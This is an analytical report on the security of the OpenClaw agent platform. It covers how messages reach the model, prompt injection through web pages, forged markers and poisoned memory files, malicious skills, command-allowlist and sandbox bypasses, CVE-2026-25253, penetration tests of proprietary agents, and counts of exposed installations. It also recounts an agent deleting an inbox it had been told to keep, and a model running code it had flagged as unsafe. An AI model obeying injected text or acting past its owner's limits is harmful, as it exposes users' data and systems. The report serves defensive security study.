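# Security Risks of Open-Source Autonomous Agent Platforms and Whether Vendor Guardrail Layers Fix Them

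## What open-source agent platforms are and where they can be attacked

An agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and a computer so that the model can carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction. For example, it can book a restaurant by opening the browser, filling in the form and adding the date to the calendar, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. Open-source platforms are free to download and alter, and users mostly run them on machines they control, such as a laptop, a home server or a rented virtual machine. The best known is OpenClaw.

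The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who had earlier founded the PDF software company PSPDFKit, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It was a weekend project that let him control his computer by WhatsApp message. It became known as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the Anthropic model that first powered it. Anthropic objected to the name, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw two days later. The post announcing the final name reported two million visitors in a single week and more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where a star is roughly a public bookmark. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu et al., 2026), records that on 3 March OpenClaw passed the star count of React, a web programming library that had been collecting stars for ten years. A second surge followed in China the same month. Stars measure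 interest and are a poor guide to how many copies are running.

Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's spread to its convenience. People with no programming background could install it and talk to it in a chat app they already used. They also argue that its worst security problems came from the choices that made it convenient, especially its wide access to the machine and a marketplace open to almost anyone.

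In February 2026 Steinberger wrote on his site steipete that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. By OpenClaw's own account, Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI, which is also a major donor. OpenClaw's sponsors include Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent, and some of its security maintainers come from Nvidia and Tencent. So at least one company that now offers to make the platform safer also helps fund and maintain it.

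### The path of one message

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation asks it over Telegram to read a web page and save a summary in their notes. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the route such a message takes through the source code, and the project's current documentation gives the default settings.

The message arrives at a channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to one messaging service and holds a token or login for that service. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, identifies which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on. A stranger who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the owner has to approve that code.

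The next component is the gateway, which receives messages, authenticates connections and routes the agent's tool calls. It runs continuously on the owner's machine. By default it accepts connections only from that machine, and according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it does not accept connections from other machines unless some form of authentication is working. The gateway also holds most of what a thief would want. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists a configuration file that may contain access tokens, a folder of messaging logins, and databases with the owner's credentials for model providers and other connected services. The databases also hold transcripts of past conversations, including any passwords or private files that appeared in them. The maintainers advise owners to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may be secret.

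Owners can now replace many stored keys with references to a password manager or similar store. But OpenClaw warns that the agent can still get a key if a plain copy remains in a file it can read.

Before the message reaches the model, the agent runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. At the start of a session, this includes several files from the agent's working folder. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists these files, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for the agent's persona and limits, USER.md for facts about the owner, and MEMORY.md for long-term notes. They are ordinary text files that an agent can rewrite with its standard tools. The runtime also adds the earlier conversation and instructions from installed skills, which are add-ons made of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar.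 Suwansathit and colleagues note that the runtime gives a skill's text the same level of trust as the operator's instructions.

The runtime then sends the context to a model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's hardware. The model needs no passwords and cannot access the disk. It returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request to take an action such as fetching a page or running a command. The main difference from conventional software, which does what its code specifies, is that any text reaching the model may change what the computer does next.

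When the runtime receives a tool call, it checks that the arguments have the right form, as OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains, and applies any tool policy the owner has set. Plug-ins can also inspect and block the call at this point. The form check alone won't stop a correctly formed request to upload a private file. The runtime fetches web pages and reads files itself. It sends shell commands, which are typed instructions that can operate nearly everything on a computer, back through the gateway to a separate process that runs them on the host (the machine where the platform is installed).

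The default settings matter most at this last step. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands on the host run by default without approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs. The maintainers say this is intentional because the agent is assumed to have a single trusted operator. Li and colleagues, who studied the March 2026 version, instead describe approval as the main human check, but add that Microsoft's security assessment found most users set it to "allow always". In both accounts, many owners have agents that run commands without anyone reviewing them first.

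The command has the permissions of the user account that OpenClaw runs under, which is often the owner's everyday login. The agent starts in a working folder but can reach other parts of the disk unless the owner turns on a sandbox, according to OpenClaw's help pages. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, system calls and network addresses a program can use. OpenClaw supports several kinds, and the standard one is a Docker container with no network connection and a read-only system disk. Sandboxing is off by default, and even when it is on, the gateway runs outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls it "not a perfect security boundary" but says it materially limits the damage.

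The result of each tool call goes back into the context, and the model keeps making calls until it writes a final reply. By default, a single attempt can run for up to 48 hours. In the Telegram example, the first call fetches the web page. From then on, a stranger's text is in the same context as the owner's request, and the tools for reading, writing and sending are still available.

### Prompt injection

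Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that the model treats as an instruction although the user never gave it. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) describes a web page with a line, hidden from human visitors, that asks the reader to upload a local configuration file to "verify" the page's accuracy. The agent reads this line along with the rest of the page and may comply, using tools it is permitted to use.

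A platform has no separate channel for telling a language model which parts of its input are data. The owner's request, the memory files and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and it computes its output from the whole sequence. Ying and colleagues compare the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command.

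Developers insert markers that separate the user's words from a tool's output, and they train models to give the user's words more weight. This makes attacks harder, but training only makes the model likely to respect the markers, and no mechanism forces it to. Attackers can also forge them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), reports work in which fake markers planted in outside content led agents to treat an attacker's text as legitimate instructions. Even perfect markers would not fully solve the problem, because owners often want the agent to act on what it reads. An owner might reasonably ask it to "deal with the requests in my inbox", which leaves the model to decide which requests to act on.

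Restricting who can message the agent does not solve this. OpenClaw warns that even if only the owner can do so, search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions. Li and colleagues use a common term, the "lethal trifecta", for the combination that makes this dangerous: the agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send information out. An ordinary personal assistant needs all three to be very useful.

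An injected instruction can also affect later sessions. If it causes the agent to add a line to MEMORY.md, the runtime will load that line into those sessions as though it were the agent's own note. Recent versions of OpenClaw record where each indexed piece of memory came from and leave out untrusted material when consolidating notes. The project acknowledges gaps, since text that arrives through a non-network tool does not trigger the warning label.

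The maintainers say they first control who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally assume that the model can be manipulated and try to limit the damage. This order is sensible, but the default installation follows it only partly, because it lets the model run unrestricted commands on the owner's machine, where a manipulated model can do a great deal of damage.

### Five routes to harm

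Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into ten attack surfaces, one for each interface where an attacker can reach it. Grouping attacks by what has to go wrong for them to succeed gives five routes, which are more useful for judging remedies.

Flaws in the platform's code let someone do what the platform should refuse. For example, OpenClaw can limit the agent to a list of permitted commands. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the check reads a command as text, while the shell that runs it applies its own rules, so the two can disagree. Many standard tools accept shortened option names, so a filter that looks for the full name of a dangerous option misses the abbreviation. The researchers also found adapters that recognised permitted senders by details a sender could change. Correcting the program fixes flaws like these.

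An installation can be exposed or misconfigured even when its code works as intended. An exposed instance is an installation whose control interface anyone on the public internet can reach. Li and colleagues trace such exposure to Docker settings, cloud deployment and, in some cases, the owner's deliberate choice. A less visible problem arises when people who do not trust each other share one agent. OpenClaw treats everyone who can message an agent as sharing its authority, so a company that connects one to a busy Slack channel in effect gives everyone in the channel the agent's access.

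Malicious skills are installed with the owner's consent. A skill usually combines a description, plain-language instructions and supporting files such as scripts, and an attacker can use any of them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that installed malware in two stages through the model's context, bypassing the command filter. Skills circulate mainly through ClawHub, the project's public registry. Li and colleagues report that in early 2026, publishing there required only a week-old GitHub account. The project now scans every ClawHub skill before installation, which makes attacks harder, but scanners are better at spotting known malware than at judging whether written instructions are malicious.

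Prompt injection requires the least from an attacker, who only has to place text where the agent will read it and doesn't need a bug, an open port or an installed add-on. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This rule is defensible for a bug tracker, since no patch to OpenClaw would make the underlying model immune to injection, but it makes the number of published flaws a poor measure of how often injection works.

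The last route is the agent's own mistakes, with no attacker involved. Ying and colleagues recount a widely reported case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's entire inbox after the user had told it not to delete any emails. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the platform compresses older parts of the conversation during long tasks. In this case, the compression removed the user's instruction, and nothing else prevented the deletion because the prohibition existed only in the conversation.

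Attackers can combine these routes. OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a weakness in how OpenClaw let the model edit the gateway's settings. The platform blocked a list of forbidden changes and allowed the rest, so an attacker whose prompt injection reached the model could try to change the rules meant to contain it. Since version 2026.4.23, the platform has allowed only a short list of harmless changes.

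### Other platforms and the problem of many copies

Many other platforms share OpenClaw's design. Its closest rival, Hermes Agent from the American company Nous Research, also has a gateway to messaging services and a loop of tool calls. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* describes a context built from files called SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Smaller relatives of OpenClaw, including NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot, appeared within two weeks in February 2026. Li and colleagues classify more than fifty derivatives and find that their makers mostly changed security, the way the agent executes tasks, or where it runs. NanoClaw, for example, builds containers into how it runs agents. All these platforms have a model whose output triggers real actions and whose input includes text from people the owner has never met.

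In their own comparison, OpenClaw's maintainers argue that their design is safer than Hermes Agent's because it can keep the gateway, which holds the credentials, separate from where commands run. The owner must switch on the settings that do this. By default, OpenClaw also runs commands on the machine that holds the credentials.

Self-hosting makes all of this harder to fix. When a company runs an assistant on its own servers, its engineers can correct a flaw or tighten a default once for every customer. With OpenClaw, the foundation can publish a new version, but each owner has to install it, and each owner chooses the settings, skills and model. The choice of model also affects security, and Steinberger advised users to pick strong ones because prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry. Open code lets outside researchers find flaws that a closed product might hide, but attackers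 can study the same code and learn from each published fix what to try on copies that haven't been updated.

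## Security audits and published vulnerability records

Flaws in the platform's own code are the best documented of the five routes to harm. Anyone who finds one in OpenClaw can report it privately on GitHub. If the maintainers accept the report, they publish an advisory, which describes a single security flaw and usually gives the affected versions and a severity rating. Many advisories also carry a CVE number, the standard public identifier. Hundreds of advisories have appeared since January 2026. Individual advisories are a good source of detail on how the software fails, but their number is a much weaker guide to how dangerous it is.

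### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 OpenClaw advisories dating from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from the start of March to mid-April. The second wave arrived while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first.

The researchers sorted the advisories by their ten attack surfaces and marked the stages of an attack at which each surface is useful to an intruder. Five of the six stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and run from getting in to doing the final damage. The researchers added the sixth, context manipulation, which covers prompt injection and similar ways of tampering with what the model reads. At this stage the attacker doesn't need to break any rule the software enforces,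 and the resulting tool call looks just like one the owner wanted.

The table gives Suwansathit and colleagues' totals, with the shares from an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories for comparison.

| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories | Share in April | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections to the control component and their authentication | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
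| Channel input | Messages arriving from chat services | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Command policy | Rules on which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Tool dispatch | Passing the model's requests to files, the browser and other tools | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Skills and plug-ins | Installing and loading add-ons | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
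| Model context | The text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Everything else | The host system, model providers and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high, because anyone who controls it can reach everything it connects. Channel input had nearly as many flaws. OpenClaw had 15 chat adapters, each with its own code for checking senders, so programmers could repeat the same mistake in each one.

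Command policy fell from first place to third even though its total rose from 46 to 77. The shares seem to depend partly on where researchers looked in a given month, so I would not rank OpenClaw's weakest parts by differences of a few points.

For several components, the study's detailed discussion uses February numbers that are older than its totals, such as 35 channel advisories when the full count is 119. The case studies closely examine actual code changes, but they draw mainly on the earlier, smaller set.

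### Trust decided separately at each point

Suwansathit and colleagues found that most OpenClaw components shared an underlying pattern. Each piece of code that received a message, opened a connection or ran a command made its own trust check at the call site, the point where it called the next piece of code. OpenClaw had no central mechanism for deciding whom or what to trust.

Two of OpenClaw's chat adapters identified permitted users by names that other people could take. Nextcloud Talk, an open-source chat service, gives every account a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at will. OpenClaw's adapter accepted either one when it checked a sender against the owner's list of permitted people, so a stranger could take a permitted person's display name and give the agent orders. The Telegram adapter also accepted usernames, which one person can give up and another can then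 claim. The project's automated tests had treated matching by username as correct, and the fix kept one of those tests but reversed its expected result.

Thirteen advisories in the February set arose because OpenClaw identified senders by name. The fixes mostly deleted code, since every affected service already supplied a permanent identifier. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen. OpenClaw still lets owners match people by name on several services, but only through settings whose names include "dangerously".

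Separate checks also allow modest flaws to combine. In the gateway chain that the researchers describe, the agent's tools accepted a gateway address without checking where it led. The agent sends an access token when it connects to a gateway, so connecting to an attacker's address would give the attacker the token. The attacker could then use a function meant for ordinary remote commands to rewrite the list of approved commands. Each assumption was reasonable by itself, but together they allowed a model's tool call to lead to control of the host.

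In a related problem with the Docker sandbox, OpenClaw passed the container's settings to Docker unchecked because it assumed that only the owner could have written them. A malicious plug-in or manipulated agent that could change those settings could escape the sandbox by giving the container access to the program that controls all containers. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues infer that isolation before the repair came entirely from Docker's defaults.

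OpenClaw stored messages between agents as though the user had typed them, because model providers' interfaces expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore send another agent instructions that appeared to come from its owner. These messages now carry a label showing their origin.

The researchers conclude that fixing one layer at a time won't reliably stop attacks that cross several layers. This is plausible, although patches alone can't prove it. Scattered checks can be safe if every one is correct, but that is hard to achieve with 15 adapters and a fast-growing program.

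### CVE-2026-25253: control through a link

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker take over an OpenClaw agent after its owner opened a malicious link. Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in their browser, and that page needs the gateway's address. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions before 2026.1.29 took the address from the link itself. The page then connected without asking and sent the owner's access token to whatever server the link named, including an attacker's.

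According to GCVE's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a public copy of the project's advisory, the attacker gained operator-level access to the gateway and could change its settings and run code on its host. Any owner who had logged in to the control page was at risk. The standard precaution of restricting the gateway to local connections did not help, because the attack went through the victim's browser, which could already connect locally.

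The security company depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* on 1 February 2026. According to this account, the company's auditing system found one weakness, and a researcher combined it with another to complete the attack.

INCIBE lists the flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA rated the technical impact as total but recorded only a proof-of-concept demonstration and no use in real attacks. It also judged that exploiting the flaw could not be readily automated. MITRE (2026) included the flaw in its investigation of OpenClaw that month, alongside a malicious skill. The flaw was serious, but none of this is evidence that anyone lost data to it.

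In both CVE-2026-25253 and the gateway chain in the Texas A&M study, OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from an untrusted source and sent a token to it. One flaw was in the browser page and the other in the agent's tools, so the maintainers had to correct the same mistake in different places. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes another way for a website to take over a local agent, which Oasis traces to the assumption that connections from the owner's own machine can be trusted.

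### The command allowlist

OpenClaw's optional allowlist of permitted commands checked each command by its text, so commands with abbreviated option names could bypass it. Suwansathit and colleagues analyse two other bypasses that the maintainers also patched in late February.

One vulnerability arose because a shell removes certain line breaks before it interprets a command, so text could pass OpenClaw's check as harmless and then run as a different command. The other involved programs that bundle many small tools into one file. OpenClaw saved approvals under the name of the bundle instead of the tool inside it, so an owner who permanently approved one shell command run this way had, in effect, approved any later one.

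The maintainers handled these as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues treat them as one design error. They recommend a checker that interprets commands as the shell would and refuses any it can't resolve. This would help, but shells are complicated, and any remaining difference between the checker and the shell could be another gap. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its approval system does not model every way a program can load further code, and users who need strong boundaries should use sandboxing and separate hosts.

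Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026), a bulletin listing 31 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, includes an allowlist flaw that affected only owners who had added a particular sorting program to their list of safe tools. The default settings don't use the allowlist, which means many of the 77 command-policy advisories concern a protection that an ordinary installation lacks. Owners without the allowlist were hardly safer, because an attacker who manipulated their agent didn't have to bypass it.

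### The Trail of Bits audit

The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. According to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), its engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in the programme's first week. They proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 public issues, and many findings were still in private disclosure.

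OpenClaw published a recap of its own security audit in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which none were critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low. The auditors used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help find flaws, and human experts then reviewed the results. The maintainers fixed all the actionable flaws in version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

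Several causes recurred. Permissions did not always carry over correctly when an agent's request passed through several steps. The platform sometimes had more than one internal name for the same thing and treated it inconsistently as a result. In other cases, it checked one resource or action and then used a different one. Long-running tasks needed repeated permission checks, because an agent could otherwise keep using access that its owner had withdrawn.

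These causes closely resemble those the Texas A&M researchers found in the spring. The maintainers had fixed hundreds of individual mistakes by then, but the auditors still found places where one part of the platform failed to account for a decision made in another.

The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of improvement because the audit and the earlier public reports came from different people using different methods. ClawBeat also does not report how much code the auditors examined or how long they spent on it. The published results come from the audited project, and OpenAI supports both that project and the audit programme.

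### The same weaknesses in proprietary agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) gives some reason to doubt that all these problems came from a weekend project growing too fast. In 2025, its IBM Research team ran penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) on two proprietary agent products that had gone through stricter development and review than is usual for open-source projects.

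One product was an assistant that diagnoses bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. Anyone able to open a bug report could hide instructions in it, using formatting that made the text invisible on the page but readable to the model. If a developer then asked the assistant to examine the report, the assistant might follow those instructions. The product's makers had treated such a request as consent to anything the agent did, which is a weak safeguard when the developer cannot see the instructions.

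The assistant could run only approved commands, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. But several approved commands had little-known features that could start other programs, and the testers used these features to gain control of the container on a test copy of the service. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of customers' connected repositories. The allowlist failed for much the same reason as OpenClaw's.

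The other product let users build chatbots and write their own tools in Python. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection back to them, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page ran users' code without involving the model, so the model could not block unsafe code there. The container could contact any outside address and held internal certificates. Its storage also persisted between sessions, so one user might be able to read another's files.

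Eykholt and colleagues then reviewed OpenClaw's design and its code as of February 2026, but did not describe a comparable attack exercise against it. They credit the maintainers with adding several layers of defence, including containers and scanning of skills. Their main practical complaint is that permissions can be set globally and for agents, sessions and tools, with complicated rules about which setting takes precedence. An owner can easily write a valid policy that doesn't do what they intended, and an automated check may not catch the mistake. OpenClaw had also listed formal verification (mathematical proof of correct behaviour) among its defences, but the researchers found that the repository for this work had disappeared.

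They consider the agent's power a deeper problem than any of these. OpenClaw can access its own code and settings, so a prompt injection could in theory make it disable its protections. Patching a bug like CVE-2026-25253 does not remove this risk as long as the agent can act as its owner.

The two products show that a commercial team with formal reviews could make the same mistake about commands, and that the containers around both products were weaker than their developers had assumed. Two products are too small a sample to establish that proprietary agents in general are as insecure as OpenClaw.

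### What the number of advisories measures

In an undated post on OpenClaw's site, Peter Steinberger wrote that GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected reports labelled critical at the highest rate, publishing 14 and closing 95. The Texas A&M total of 470 by mid-April is close enough to 535 to suggest that the researchers counted published advisories, which had already passed the maintainers' review.

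Steinberger's examples of rejected reports include complaints that the agent runs commands or that plug-ins execute code, which are things the product is meant to do. The maintainers were judging their own software, so the rejection rate is not a neutral measure of quality. Their bias also makes the 535 published reports more credible, because the maintainers agreed that something was wrong despite having the most reason to deny it.

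The totals also depend heavily on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, and increasingly on how much software is used to find them. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, reported that its autonomous system had found 15 of the first 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, more than any other source at the time. Suwansathit and colleagues call that first wave a coordinated audit, but it was probably less coordinated than that if its largest contributor found only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities.

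Older and more established projects have had similar experiences. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the issues across 25 projects, and that some led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program administrators commonly use to log in to servers. Trail of Bits warns that maintainers now have to separate real flaws from many plausible false ones. In January the project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for vulnerability reports, after a flood of technical-sounding submissions that described nothing exploitable.

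OpenClaw's total of published vulnerability records tripled in the last twelve days of February, but many of the flaws had probably been there for some time, so the increase did not mean that the software had become three times as dangerous. Steinberger says that new reports have since dropped significantly and credits the project's hardening work. That may well be part of the reason, but researchers may also have moved on to newer targets, and clearer rules about what counts may have discouraged weak reports.

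Those rules matter most for prompt injection, because normally no advisory will be published when instructions on a web page cause an agent to send out private files. In October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* page still pointed to the list of findings closed without action. But the project's OpenClaw trust site lists prompt injection first among the risks and states that "Nothing is out of scope", so a researcher could reasonably be unsure which policy applies.

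Some prompt injection cases qualify as vulnerabilities in the platform itself. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) describes how OpenClaw inserted the name of its working folder into the model's standing instructions without filtering it. An attacker who could get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a specially written name could therefore add their own instructions. The advisory rates the severity 8.6 out of 10. The maintainers could fix the code that inserted the folder name, whereas an ordinary malicious email gives them no comparable flaw to fix.

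The 11 advisories about the model's context therefore seriously understate the danger from prompt injection, because their 2.3% share mostly reflects what the project agrees to call a vulnerability. The advisory count also understates the risk for agents that several people share. OpenClaw's *Trust model* describes the limits that owners can place on teammates as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", and the maintainers normally reject reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. A company that relies on these guardrails to isolate users from each other may be taking a large risk that will never appear in the count.

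For similar reasons, OpenClaw's total can't be fairly compared with those of other AI packages. A fair comparison would need projects with similar scrutiny and similar rules about what counts, and would have to account for their size and use. A rival with ten advisories might be much safer, or it might have attracted less attention. Companies that run agents on their own servers can also fix flaws without publishing anything. The IBM tests are more informative than a ranking of totals would be, because one team applied its own standards to both commercial products, but they don't provide a rate of flaws comparable with OpenClaw's.

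Advisories also leave out how many people are running the affected code. Version 2026.1.29 and later fixed CVE-2026-25253, but owners who didn't update remained vulnerable.

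## Internet scans of exposed installations

Internet scans partly show how many people run OpenClaw and how many run old versions. Companies such as Censys regularly try to connect to addresses across the public internet and index the services that respond. Security firms used this method to count exposed instances, and their totals for 2026 range from about 17,500 to more than 600,000. Much of the difference comes from the firms counting different things.

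### How a scanner finds an agent

OpenClaw's gateway normally listens on port 18789, one of the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. A scanner tries that port at one address after another and requests a web page from each. It can recognise OpenClaw's control page by its title, icon or a digital fingerprint of its contents.

Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) compared several of these techniques on the company's own scan data. A search by page title found about 17,500 instances. Only 47.3% of them were on the default port, 18789, so a scan limited to that port would have missed about half. Another 49% were on the two standard web ports, often because the owner had put a reverse proxy (a program that accepts outside connections and passes them to a local service) in front of OpenClaw.

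Scanners can sometimes also identify the version, because the control page loads files whose names change with each release. The page title gives a rougher date, because the project has changed its name more than once and the title shows the name used at the time.

A scanner can also see whether the page asks for a token or password, but it can learn little about how strong it is without trying to break in. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

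Cruz also describes how owners exposed their agents. Many wanted to reach the agent from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and set the gateway to accept connections from every network. OpenClaw's control page then did not work over an unencrypted connection, and its error message named a setting that relaxed the check. Other owners used a reverse proxy, which could make OpenClaw treat a stranger's connection as local and leave the agent with no login.

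### The counts from January to October

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported that the number of instances grew from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January. In February, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* breaks down that figure. A press report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives a later total from SecurityScorecard.

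The spring figures are harder to check. VentureBeat published the result of a live Censys search by Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks. A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts (2026) published its own Censys search, including the exact query, in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes a public list of instances without explaining how its operators compiled it, and the page also advertises a security product.

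The latest count comes from Censys data that Sabin (2026) reported for Axios in October in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. The OpenClaw figure appears in ClawBeat's AI-written summary of that article, published under the same title (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Scanner | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
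| 3 February | Hunt.io | Pages titled with any of the project's three names | about 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Distinct instances seen on port 18789 over 13 days | more than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Instances matched by page icon | 40,214 |
| February, later total | SecurityScorecard | Running total of exposed instances | more than 135,000 |
| 24 March | Censys, searched by Maor | Internet-facing instances, query not given | almost 500,000 |
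| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | Recently seen instances on four ports | 63,070 |
| By June, undated | Public watchboard | "Publicly reachable active" instances | 605,904 |
| October | Censys | Exposed control panels | more than 54,000 |

Changes in method account for part of the early growth. SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, then matched page icons and reached 40,214. Censys left the newest title, "OpenClaw Control", out of its January search, so it probably missed recently updated installations. Bitsight's total is cumulative, so a server online for one afternoon counts as much as one online for all 13 days.

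The two March figures are the hardest to reconcile because both came from Censys, one week apart, yet one is about eight times the other. CyberDesserts counted only instances that Censys had detected since 30 March, and only on four ports. If half of all instances were still on other ports, as Hunt.io had found in February, a wider search might have returned about 130,000, still far below half a million. Maor's search may have included old records or several records for one machine, but nobody can check this without the query. The 63,070 figure is more reliable, although probably too low.

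### Adding two search engines together

In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a group of OpenClaw flaws called Claw Chain, and reports of the flaws cited 245,000 exposed servers. That figure adds about 65,000 results from Shodan to about 180,000 from ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices. Both scan the same internet, so many servers could have been counted twice.

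Shodan and ZoomEye together found between 180,000 and 245,000 distinct servers, assuming that neither list contains duplicates of its own. The lower figure applies if ZoomEye found all 65,000 servers that Shodan found, and the higher figure if the lists don't overlap. Narrowing the range requires knowing how many servers appear in both lists.

ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* instead gives the number of exposed installations as about 65,000 to 180,000. This avoids the double counting but treats the results of two searches as the low and high ends of one estimate. If ZoomEye's 180,000 results were all real and distinct, the true number would be at least 180,000.

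### Reachable, unauthenticated, unpatched and compromised

An instance is exposed if it can be reached from the internet, even if it requires a password. It is unauthenticated if anyone who reaches it can use it, and unpatched if it runs a version with a known flaw. It is compromised only if an intruder has gained access. Each condition needs its own evidence, but reports on OpenClaw have often conflated them.

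Censys found that most of the instances it saw in January still required a token, as Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Other accounts were less careful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, cites more than 900 gateways without authentication, and BeyondMachines' *Clawdbot Security Issues* gives more than 1,000. Those figures are suspiciously close to the roughly 1,000 reachable instances that Censys and Bitsight recorded before the late-January surge, so either almost every early installation lacked authentication or someone counted every reachable installation as unauthenticated.

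Hunt.io describes all 17,500 instances it found as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, the malicious-link flaw, but a page title can't show whether an instance is vulnerable. Hunt.io also describes the flaw as a page that gives stored keys to anyone who requests them, which is a different flaw from the one in the official record. Penligent, a security vendor, later repeated both the number and the description.

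SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 (32%) of its 40,214 exposed instances open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on the machine. Techzine nevertheless described all 40,000 as vulnerable in its headline. HEAL Security reports that 78% of the exposed instances, or more than 31,000, still carried one of the project's older names, so SecurityScorecard must have applied a stricter test than the name.

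Even among the 12,812 machines, a stranger could not simply connect to and control every one. Techzine lists three flaws behind the warning: one requires the owner to open a link, one involves a malicious project path in the Mac app, and one is an escape from the Docker sandbox. The link attack also works on local-only installations, which internet scans cannot find. The number of unpatched exposed instances is therefore a poor estimate of how many people were at risk from these flaws.

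The evidence that attackers had already broken in is even weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* presented this as a sign that attackers were already gaining access through exposed agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also took it to indicate compromise. But a link between an address and an earlier breach doesn't show that anyone entered through OpenClaw, or even that OpenClaw was installed at the time. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so the breach may have involved a previous customer.

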